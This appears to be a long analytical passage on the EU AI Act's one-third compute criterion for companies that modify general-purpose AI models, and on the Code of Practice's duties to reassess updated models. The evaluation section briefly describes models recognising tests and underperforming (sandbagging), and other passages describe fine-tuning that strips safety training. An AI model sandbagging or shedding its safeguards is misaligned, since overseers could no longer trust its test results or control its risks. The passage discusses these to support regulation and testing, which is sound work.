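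The simple formula also omits the extra computation needed to relate the tokens in a long text to one another. The Commission treats this as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. Almost any model meets that condition, because a twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000, and general-purpose models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more. But the extra computation can be substantial when developers train on very long inputs, so the hardware-based approach may be safer there.

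Both approaches count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Cursor trained Composer 2 in an 8-bit format, which costs less per operation than the 16-bit formats that developers also use, but the guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. In the hardware formula, H must be the chip's peak speed for the format the developer used.

### A worked example with 70 billion parameters

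Suppose a developer trained a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the architecture formula, the original compute is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that trains all the weights would reach it after

2.1 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^12 tokens

or 5 trillion. As expected, this is a third of the original 15 trillion.

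The European Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and runs at 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the modifier would need about 1.2 million GPU hours to reach the threshold, or 49 days on 1,000 chips running without a break. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents would use 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

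The April draft set a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which corresponds to about 8 billion tokens for a model of this size. The final rule raised the limit for this model 630-fold, to 5 trillion tokens, but only tenfold for a model just above 10^23 FLOP. The move to a ratio therefore most helped companies that modify large ordinary models.

### When the original compute is unknown

The calculation requires a figure that the original provider may never have published. The European Commission therefore allows a fallback, but only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it either. The modifier then compares its compute with a fixed threshold:

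- a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model carries systemic risk;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22, if it does not.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback is 63 times lower than the true third. A modifier would reach the fallback after about 79 billion tokens, or 19 hours on the same 1,000 chips, and the true third after 5 trillion tokens, or 49 days. For a model with systemic risk that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the true third is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the fallback is 50 times lower.

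The fallback is stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute whenever that compute is above the threshold for the model's class, and the gap grows with the compute. For ordinary models, the gap can approach a factor of 100, since the original compute can be almost anything up to 10^25 FLOP. For models with systemic risk, the gap has no upper limit. The fallback is more lenient only in unusual cases, for example if the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk even though it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

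A modifier therefore has good reason to find or estimate the original figure. An estimate is often possible for open-weight models, because the number of parameters is visible and developers sometimes publish the number of training tokens. If they don't, the modifier can ask. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines contractual approaches for providers and licensees, and a clause requiring the provider to disclose its training compute would fit well in such a contract.

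Oddly, the fallback can set very different thresholds for two models trained with nearly the same compute. Suppose neither model's compute is disclosed, and one is slightly below 10^25 FLOP and the other slightly above. A modifier of the first becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but a modifier of the second, which is in the systemic-risk class, can use 100 times as much before becoming one. The modifier also needs to know which class the model belongs to, which is hard to work out when its compute is undisclosed.

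It is also unclear what happens if the figure comes to light later, because the Commission does not address this. A company that used 10^23 FLOP to modify the 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the fallback threshold, but its compute would be less than 2% of the true original figure. If the original provider then published that figure, the company could fairly argue that it was no longer a provider, or had never been one.

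### How much a 30% error matters

The European Commission allows an overall error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. An estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true figure lies between about 4.4 × 10^24 and 8.2 × 10^24.

The one-third ratio contains two estimates, and their errors can point in opposite directions. The Commission does not work out the consequences, so what follows is an inference from its text. Let r be the estimated ratio. If the modifier has overestimated its own compute and underestimated the original by the full margin, the true ratio is

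r × 0.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.54r

If both errors go the other way, it is

r × 1.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.86r

The true ratio could be as low as 0.54r or as high as 1.86r, where r is the estimated ratio. It is therefore certain to exceed a third only if r is above about 0.62, and certain to be below a third only if r is below about 0.18. If r is between those values, the modifier cannot be sure whether the true ratio exceeds a third. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this range covers modifications that use roughly 2.7 to 9.3 trillion tokens.

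In practice the uncertainty is often smaller, because a modifier that uses the same formula for both compute figures makes many of the same errors in both, and these cancel out in the ratio. For example, a slight error in the parameter count changes both figures by the same factor. The full range matters most when the two figures come from different methods, such as the original provider's hardware records and the modifier's own token count.

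The guidelines contain no rule for ratios within this range. Since the Commission accepts a good-faith estimate within the margin, a company with a best estimate of 0.30 can probably treat itself as below the threshold. It can't adjust the figures to get below the threshold, because the margin covers only estimates that reflect its best judgement. Providers must document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. A modifier below the threshold isn't a provider, but it would struggle to show the AI Office why it isn't one without the same records.

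### Below a third but above 10^25

Suppose a provider trained an ordinary model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using a further 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio is 0.30, so the modifier does not become a provider under the one-third criterion. But the total compute used for the finished model is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

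In April the EU AI Office had a rule for this case. The modifier would be presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk if the sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office pointed out that nobody would otherwise have assessed that risk, because the original provider had no duty to do so. The European Commission left this rule out of the final guidelines without explaining why.

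This gap is an inference from the two texts, and the Commission has not acknowledged it. The gap is narrow because a modification of less than a third can take a model past 10^25 FLOP only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24. Adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25. If the original used less than that, any modifier who takes the total past 10^25 must have added more than a third, and so becomes a provider anyway.

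The Commission would still have arguments against a modifier that falls within the gap. The presumption in Article 51(2), which the guidelines cannot override, concerns the compute used to train a model, whoever paid for it, and the Commission's own counting rules include the compute behind inherited weights. The Commission could also return to the legal test and argue that a move into the systemic-risk class is itself a significant change. A modifier could answer that the Commission had published a numerical criterion, removed the one rule that covered this case and then enforced that rule anyway. The modifier has the stronger argument on the wording of the guidelines, but a company in this position would be wise to contact the AI Office before releasing the model.

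Merging models can produce the same result with almost no new compute. If a company averages the weights of two ordinary models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model has a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under the counting rules. The merger itself uses far less than a third of the compute used to train either original.

### When several companies modify the same model

Several companies often modify an open model in turn. For example, one trains a base model further, a second adapts the result to a language, and a third specialises it for a profession. The European Commission compares "the modification" with "the original model" but doesn't explain whether to add together the compute used for successive modifications.

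Suppose the base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Company A modifies it using 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B then modifies A's version using another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Each modification used 30% as much compute as the base model, and together they used 60%.

The guidelines support at least three readings:

- **Each company counts its own compute against the base model.** Both are at 30%, and neither is a provider.
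- **Each company counts its own compute against the version it received.** A is at 30% and B at 23%, because B started from a model that already embodied 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Again neither is a provider.
- **The last company counts all changes since the base model.** B is at 60% and becomes a provider, although half of the work was A's.

The first two fit the wording better. The criterion concerns the compute used for a modification, and the Commission uses it to decide whether the company that made that modification is responsible. Making B a provider because of A's work would also fit poorly with recital 109, which limits a modifier's duties to its own modification.

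The drawback is that a model can change greatly without any modifier becoming its provider. Under the second reading, each company in a chain can add almost a third to the total it inherits. After three companies, the model's total compute could be nearly 2.4 times the original (4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3 ≈ 2.37). The systemic-risk threshold applies to the finished model's total compute, including the compute behind inherited weights. A chain of small modifications could therefore take a model past 10^25 FLOP even if no modifier exceeds the one-third limit.

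A single company that modifies the same model in stages has a weaker case for counting each stage separately. If four training runs of 10% each were counted on their own, any modifier could avoid the criterion by splitting its work. The Commission has not said whether a modifier's successive runs on the same weights should be added up, but it treats everything an original provider does after pre-training as one continuous lifecycle, and the same logic suggests they should be. Separate versions that start from the same base should each have their own ratio. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the original Kimi weights, so each version's ratio should count only the compute that went into that version.

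## What a modifier must do above the line, and who answers below it

The duties of a company that passes the one-third threshold depend mainly on the model it started from. If that model carried no systemic risk, the company mostly has to document its changes. If it did, the company takes on the same evaluation duties as the developer of a frontier model. A company that stays below a third has neither set of duties, so it is unclear who is responsible for the effects of its changes.

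### Modifying an ordinary model

For ordinary models, the European Commission applies the limit in recital 109, so the duties cover only the modification. The modifier's technical documentation, and the information it gives to companies that build on the model, need only describe what it changed. Its copyright policy and summary of training content need only cover the data it used for the modification. The modifier doesn't have to reconstruct what the original developer trained on, which it usually couldn't do. A modifier from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

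A modifier that releases its version as open source does not have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it cannot bar commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The weights and basic technical information must be public. The modifier also cannot charge for access or host the model only on a website that carries paid advertising, which counts as making money from it.

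A modifier doesn't inherit the original developer's exemption. A free licence normally allows the modifier to publish its own version on closed terms, but if the modifier does so, it must document its modification.

A modifier on this track has no duty to evaluate systemic risk unless the finished model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model that took 6 × 10^24 to train, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission counts the compute used to train the original model. The Act therefore presumes that the modified model carries systemic risk, even though the original did not. The company must notify the Commission and follow the second track.

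A provider may persuade the Commission that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP isn't among the most advanced, but under the same counting rule, any modified version also has a total above 10^25. Oddly, a modifier that becomes the provider of such a version would apparently have to notify the Commission and argue the case again.

### Modifying a model with systemic risk

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then has all the duties in Article 55, including evaluations, as well as those in Article 53, without the open-source exemptions. A modifier can check whether the original model is on the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish and keep up to date under Article 52(6).

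The Commission spells out the recital 109 limit only for the duties in Article 53. A modifier could argue that the recital covers a provider's obligations in general, and that it therefore only has to evaluate what it changed. This argument would help little, because testers can only test the whole model and cannot measure how much a modification on its own would help someone plan a cyberattack.

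The modifier might save more work by reusing the original provider's results. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows signatories to rely on parts of a model's earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate. But the modifier has to see that assessment first. The original provider sends the AI Office its full Model Report, which justifies why the risks are acceptable, and at most publishes a summary without the sensitive details. Without a contract that gives it access, the modifier may have to repeat the tests. Even with access, it would have to explain why the old results still hold after a change that the Commission expects to alter the risk significantly.

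Smaller companies that sign the Code may put less detail in their Model Reports. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is openly downloadable. If a modifier's training makes an open-weight model more capable than every openly downloadable one, this exemption doesn't apply, and the modifier must protect the new weights against theft even though anyone can download the originals.

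### From compute budget to release

A modifier on this track has two weeks to notify the Commission, like any other provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026), the period begins when the model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modification that passes the one-third threshold meets this requirement if the original model has systemic risk.

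The two weeks can therefore begin before training starts. The Commission reasons that developers can estimate the total compute beforehand because they allocate it in advance.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code wants to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On 1 February 2027 it approves a compute budget of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of the original training compute, and it plans to release the modified model on 1 June.

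| Date in 2027 | Step | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Estimate the compute for the modification and compare it with the original | Guidelines |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52(1) |
| 15 March | Last day to approve a safety framework, if the company notified on 15 February | Code |
| 22 March | Last day to give the AI Office that framework, if the company approved it on 15 March | Code |
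| Before 1 June | Complete the full assessment, including evaluations | Article 55 and the Code |
| 1 June | Release the model and give the AI Office the Model Report | Code |
| 22 June | Last day for the complete report, if the company qualifies for a delay | Code |

The safety framework is a document that explains how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The Code of Practice sets two deadlines for approving it, one four weeks after notification and the other two weeks before release. The pre-release deadline can fall first when a project is short. On 10,000 H100 chips, at the Commission's assumed speed and utilisation, the training in this example would take 28 days. If the company wanted to release the model on 22 March, it would have to approve the framework by 8 March.

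The delay to 22 June is available only if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must also promptly submit an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape.

In the notification, the company must state, to two significant figures, the compute that triggered it, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it estimated that figure. Given the 30% margin of error, the second digit may mean little. Article 52(1) also requires the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For a modifier, this depends on the ratio of its compute to the original model's, so it makes sense to report the original model's compute too, or explain why the fallback threshold was used.

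If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The company's duties then date from the day the model first met the requirement, which may be long before the designation.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks its model carries no systemic risk can present its arguments with the notification. Under Article 52(2), the provider has the burden of proving that its model is an exception because of its "specific characteristics". The European Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

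The most useful evidence is about what the model can do. A provider should submit benchmark results or, if it hasn't finished training, forecasts based on how performance improves with scale. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, the amount and selection of its training data, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

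For many modifiers, the best argument may be that the model is old. Because the Commission compares models with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, a company that modifies a 2025 model in 2027 might be able to show that even its improved version is well behind the leading models. The guidelines describe no automatic way for an ageing model to leave the systemic-risk class, so the modifier would have to make this case itself.

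Existing or planned safeguards don't count as evidence, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't remove the model's capabilities. The company can use the filter later as part of the mitigation that Article 55 requires.

It is less clear what happens if the modification removes a dangerous capability, for example by erasing most of the model's knowledge of virology. The company could present this as a characteristic of the model and support it with test results, but the model might still rival the most advanced ones in other areas.

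Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and further training could easily count as such a change.

Once the Commission has designated a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, Article 52(5) allows the provider to ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article gives no equivalent right to a provider whose arguments the Commission rejected after a notification.

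### Who answers for smaller changes

The European Commission places Article 55 duties on heavy modifiers because, in its view, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how their changes will affect the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and should include them in its own assessment.

The Commission doesn't state that implication, and it doesn't strictly follow. A provider might be unable to foresee the effects of many small changes as well as large ones. But without that implication, nobody would have to consider what happens when another company modifies a frontier model using 30% of its original training compute.

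The Code of Practice places part of this responsibility on the original provider. The provider's safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. When it judges whether the risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for people disabling its safeguards. After release, it must monitor the model, for example by watching software repositories and recording breaches of its terms of use. It must also help modifiers report serious incidents. The Code does not require it to evaluate every modified version.

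The original provider would have to foresee some very large modifications. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier can use up to 10^25 without becoming a provider, the amount the Act treats as a sign of a frontier model. The original provider can't carry out training runs of that size for every purpose a modifier might have. It can try attacks that need little compute, such as fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests, and extrapolate from the results. The Commission's assumption is therefore weakest for the largest modifications below the threshold.

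Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, doubt that original developers can predict or address the risks of every modification. Small changes can be a problem too, since the research they review shows that cheap fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

A provider that offers fine-tuning only through its API can make up for limited foresight by screening customers' training data, testing the resulting models and withdrawing access. A provider that publishes its weights can do none of this for copies that others hold. The Code commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but taking down a download page does not delete existing copies. The Code's security commitment also ends once the weights are public.

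An open-weight provider therefore has to meet most of its responsibility before release. It can test versions it has deliberately fine-tuned for harm, and it can hold back the weights at first, which the Code gives as an example of a safeguard. It seems fair to hold the provider responsible for publishing a model that others could predictably make dangerous, but it is much harder to argue that the provider should have foreseen what a stranger would do two years later with a training method that didn't yet exist. In that case, probably nobody has breached a duty under Article 55.

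If the original model has no systemic risk, its provider has no Article 55 duties that could extend to other people's modifications. Modifiers below the threshold still have to comply with other laws. Williams and colleagues point to EU data protection law, which applies when modifiers fine-tune on personal data, and to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for digital products.

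### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

The EU places direct duties on modifiers above the threshold and an implied duty on the original provider below it. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compared these two approaches a few months before the Commission published its guidelines. They define modification more broadly than a compute test can, because they include scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps or act as an agent. Scaffolding may need no training.

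**Direct duties on modifiers** could include registering with a regulator, testing the modified model, repairing damaged safeguards and reporting incidents. The tests could be lighter than the original developer's. A modifier might only have to show that its version stays within the original's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Similarly, in aviation, a company that modifies a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe, but minor changes face lighter checks.

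The main advantage is that the regulator can act against the company that created the risk, without relying on the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what they had to do, and regulators could see from a register alone who was modifying which models.

The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would cost small firms proportionately more, and there may not be enough experts to write and review so many safety cases. Some modifiers would also struggle to comply because a company that fine-tunes through an API may not notice that it has weakened a safeguard,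 or may be unable to repair it.

The one-third criterion avoids the problem of covering too many modifiers by exempting nearly all of them, including those who deliberately remove safeguards using little compute.

**Duties on original developers** could include testing how modifications might increase risk, monitoring fine-tuning through their APIs and vetting customers. Developers might have to block modifications above, say, 10% of the original compute unless they carried out extra checks. They could also build a buffer into their safety cases and tell customers which changes would exceed it.

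This approach covers a small number of well-resourced companies, and Williams and colleagues note that many of them say they already take some of these measures. But a regulator would have no direct power over a modifier that ignored the developer's terms. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules barred the developer from doing. If developers had to answer for every modification, they would have reason to forbid useful ones and to keep customers' data for longer. Many of the measures are impractical for open models, and covert fine-tuning can get past the controls on closed ones.

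Policymakers could also avoid new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm. Tort law can cover risks that nobody thought to regulate, but it applies only after harm occurs, and claimants may lack the information to prove that a developer was careless. Guidance is quick to issue, but many small modifiers may lack the resources to follow it.

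Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first and including downstream modifications in any regulation of original developers. They would add direct duties for modifiers only if these measures left serious risks. They found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

They also sketch how a regulator could choose which modifiers to cover. The rules would already have to cover the original model. A modifier would then be in scope if it knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. A modifier in scope would have to register and show either that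 the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the increase.

Compute is only one of several signals in this scheme, and the suggested threshold is much lower than the EU's. The proposed starting point, described as "very high", is 10% of the compute that brings an original model under regulation. With a 10^25 FLOP threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP. For a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the EU's one-third criterion allows more than 160 times as much.

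Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on modifiers judging their own risks. A company that accidentally damaged a safeguard, and had no reason to suspect it, would fall outside the rules. Someone who removed safeguards to cause harm would be unlikely to register, but the regulator could at least act against them for not registering.

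## When a company changes its own model: the Code's duties to reassess

The one-third criterion doesn't apply to a provider that updates its own model. If the provider has signed the Code, it must instead check whether its last justification for accepting the model's systemic risks still holds.

Under Measure 1.2, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to run light checks at many points in a model's lifecycle and a full assessment at a few important ones.

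### Lighter tests at points the company sets

A lighter-touch evaluation may be no more than an automated set of questions, and it doesn't have to meet the standards for a full assessment. The company runs these tests at "trigger points" of its own choosing. The Code gives six examples of what can define one:

- time, such as once a month;
- training compute, such as each time the total grows by a set amount;
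- development stage, such as the end of a round of fine-tuning;
- user access, such as the move from a closed trial to a public release;
- inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to produce answers rather than to learn;
- affordances, such as a new tool or permission to act without a person's approval.

A company can combine these, leave some out or add others. It must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives in full.

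METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a list might look like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. The developer tests at each doubling of "effective compute", which usually means training compute adjusted for improvements in method. It also tests after each phase of post-training, when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks, and before opening the model to new teams, giving it new tools, or relying on it for significant internal operations. METR does not present the document as a recommendation or as state of the art, and leaves a blank where the company should justify its trigger points. That justification may be the hardest part to write, because a company has to explain why it tests at each doubling and not, say, at each 50% increase.

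Between trigger points, the company monitors the model in use. It might collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, or look for traces of the model in public forums and known malware. If it runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This access requirement doesn't apply to models on the reduced procedure for "similarly safe or safer" models. The company can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

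The AI Office has encouraged companies to draw on records of real use. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Office gave signatories a presentation on 17 July 2026 about how these records can complement pre-release tests. They matter for re-evaluation because users may find abilities that the company's own testers missed.

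If the tests, the monitoring or a serious incident point to a problem, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment, or go straight to a full one.

### The four steps of a full assessment

A full assessment involves much more than running tests:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations, outside information such as incident records, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
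3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The first step always covers four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people; and humans losing control of the model. The company adds any other risks it identifies.

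In the third step, the company compares the results with the criteria it set in its framework. For the four standard risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on capability, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, for example because its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company chooses how much risk to accept but can't easily loosen that limit just before a launch, because it has already written it down.

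Some frameworks make an exception through a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

A company must complete a full assessment before it first places a model on the market. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, that normally happens only once per base model. Measure 7.6 applies after that.

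### What the Code expects of the tests

Evaluations in a full assessment must meet the standards in Appendix 3. The first is scientific rigour, which means the results must be accurate within the test, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. Accuracy within the test calls for large enough samples and for keeping test questions out of the training data.

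The second standard concerns elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. A model can score badly on a test because its testers wrote poor instructions, gave it too little time or failed to connect a useful tool. It may also recognise the test and underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues therefore set two minimum requirements. Testers must try at least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must give it the same kind of tools and surrounding software that it will have in practice. Under the second requirement, a new product can make an old test result obsolete even if nobody has retrained the model.

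The tests must also measure how well the safeguards work, to the extent that the company relies on them to judge the risk acceptable. Testers should attack the safeguards, for example by fine-tuning the model to ignore them.

Under Appendix 3, evaluation teams also need expertise in both testing and the risk in question, enough computing power, and access to a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that tests a major update in a week should expect to explain why.

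Independent outside evaluators must also take part. "Independent" excludes anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A company can go without them if the reduced procedure applies, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

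These standards make a full assessment expensive for a company that updates its models every few weeks, so it matters a great deal which updates require one.

### When the justification stops holding

Under the first paragraph of Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification "has been materially undermined". This takes more than editing the report, because Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment whenever this condition is met, and the updated report must be based on the results.

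"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof, so a company can't wait until somebody has demonstrated that the model is dangerous. "Materially" is harder to interpret, because the Code's glossary doesn't define it. Readers are meant to interpret the Code's terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That favours reassessment in doubtful cases, though a company could reply that the Code also calls for effort in proportion to the risk.

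The measure gives five examples of reasonable grounds.

**A condition that the company listed in advance has come true.** The Model Report has to include such a list.

**The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed, or will change, materially.** Examples are further post-training, access to additional tools and more inference compute.

None of these requires a minimum amount of training compute, and the last two may involve none. For example, letting a model reason for ten times longer before answering does not change its weights, but the model may solve problems it previously failed. If the difference is material, the provider must carry out a full assessment.

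Post-training is one way a model can change materially, but the company still has to judge whether a given round did so. The Code has no safe harbour for small runs, so a company can't rely on low compute alone to show that a change was immaterial.

**The way people use the model has changed.** This can happen without any action by the provider, for example if many customers start using a general chatbot model to operate industrial equipment. Model developers rarely see everything their customers build, so applying this ground depends heavily on monitoring.

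**A serious incident or near miss has occurred.** The incident can involve a "similar" model instead of the company's own, including a competitor's. This example makes more sense as an illustration of the general test, so that an incident counts if it suggests that the company's own justification is wrong. Read in isolation, the example would cover any near miss in the industry.

A model can need a new assessment if the old one no longer looks reliable, even when neither the model nor its use has changed. For example, researchers might find a better way to test for a dangerous ability, or show that good behaviour in a popular test doesn't carry over to real use.

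Measure 7.6 thus covers much more than modifications. It is also much less predictable than a compute ratio, since two careful companies could disagree about whether the same update was material.

### Conditions written down in advance

For the first of the five grounds, Measure 7.2, point 2 requires a company to list in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". The company must write this list when it asks the AI Office to accept that the model is safe enough, before it knows which future updates the conditions might delay.

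Suppose a company considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable for three reasons: the model completes only 15% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, it can't run programs by itself, and a filter blocks nearly all harmful requests. A useful list of changes that would undermine this reasoning would include a success rate above 25%, any release that lets the model run programs, and any method that gets past the filter in more than 2% of attempts. If the company later connects the model to a computer, nobody needs to debate what "materially" means, because the company has already accepted that its argument depended on the model being unable to run programs.

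A vague condition, such as "if the model's capabilities increase significantly", only repeats the general test. The Code doesn't specify how many conditions a report should contain or how precise they should be, and companies have an obvious reason to keep them vague. The AI Office can push for more precise conditions because it receives the reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. Outsiders mostly can't, because companies publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for allowing so little public scrutiny.

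In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms providers partly define themselves, including what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

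Her criticism is only partly fair to the Code, which commits signatories to keep track of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. It applies better to updates that a company decides not to reassess. The AI Office will receive a report on a full assessment, but when a company decides that an update was immaterial, it creates at most an internal record, which the Office will see only if it asks.

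### Deadlines for finishing and reporting

Under the second paragraph of Measure 7.6, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update to the Model Report must finish both the full assessment and the report before it releases the change. If the company instead discovers a change or problem that triggers an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them, which the Code doesn't define.

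| What happened | Deadline for the full assessment | Deadline for giving the AI Office the updated report |
|---|---|---|
| The company made a material change and wants to release it | Before release | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| The company discovered a material change or problem | Within a reasonable time of learning about it | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
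| Six months have passed for one of the company's most capable models | In time for the report | At least every six months |

The update is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, and the five days start then. A company could approve a report on a Monday, release the new version that afternoon and give the AI Office the report the following Monday. Under Measure 7.7, it could also ask to delay the report by up to 15 further business days, on the same terms as for a new model. It would then have to supply an interim report that includes the list of conditions.

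The AI Office may therefore see the assessment of an important update only after the public has the new version. These measures do not require the Office to approve the update before release.

The rule on finishing before release doesn't cover an update that a company uses only internally, since the company hasn't made it available on the market. Measure 4.2 still applies, so the company may continue developing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A material change in an internal version can also require an updated report within a reasonable time.

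### A report every six months

The third paragraph of Measure 7.6 adds a timetable. If a model is among a company's own most capable models on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
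- The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified systemic risk.

The first exception omits the word "materially", which appears in most of the other triggers. Read literally, the first paragraph never requires a company that makes only small changes to update its report, but the third still does because the model has changed. The omission may be a drafting accident, but it gives the timetable a separate purpose, which is to cover models that change a little at a time.

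The second exception can be read in two ways. Companies often replace their best model with a stronger version trained from the same base. In ordinary language, the stronger version is a more capable model about to reach the market, but under the Commission's interpretation it is the same model, which is already on the market and so can't be placed there again. The glossary adds to the uncertainty because "model" sometimes covers many versions together and, in comparisons, a single version. The two readings differ little in practice if the launch goes ahead on time, because the stronger version will normally need its own full assessment before release. The Code doesn't address what happens if the launch is delayed by several months.

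Measure 1.3 sets a separate timetable for reviewing the safety framework. At least every 12 months, starting from when it places the model on the market, a company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company is following it. It must check sooner if it has reason to seriously doubt either. A large update could therefore require two reviews, one of the model and one of the procedures for assessing it, including the trigger points.

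### Reusing results that are still appropriate

In each full assessment, Measure 1.2 lets a company go through the four steps "without needing to duplicate" the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks. This rule applies to any model, and the company still has to reach a new conclusion about each risk. The reduced procedure for similarly safe models is separate, with its own conditions, and exempts a company from some duties altogether.

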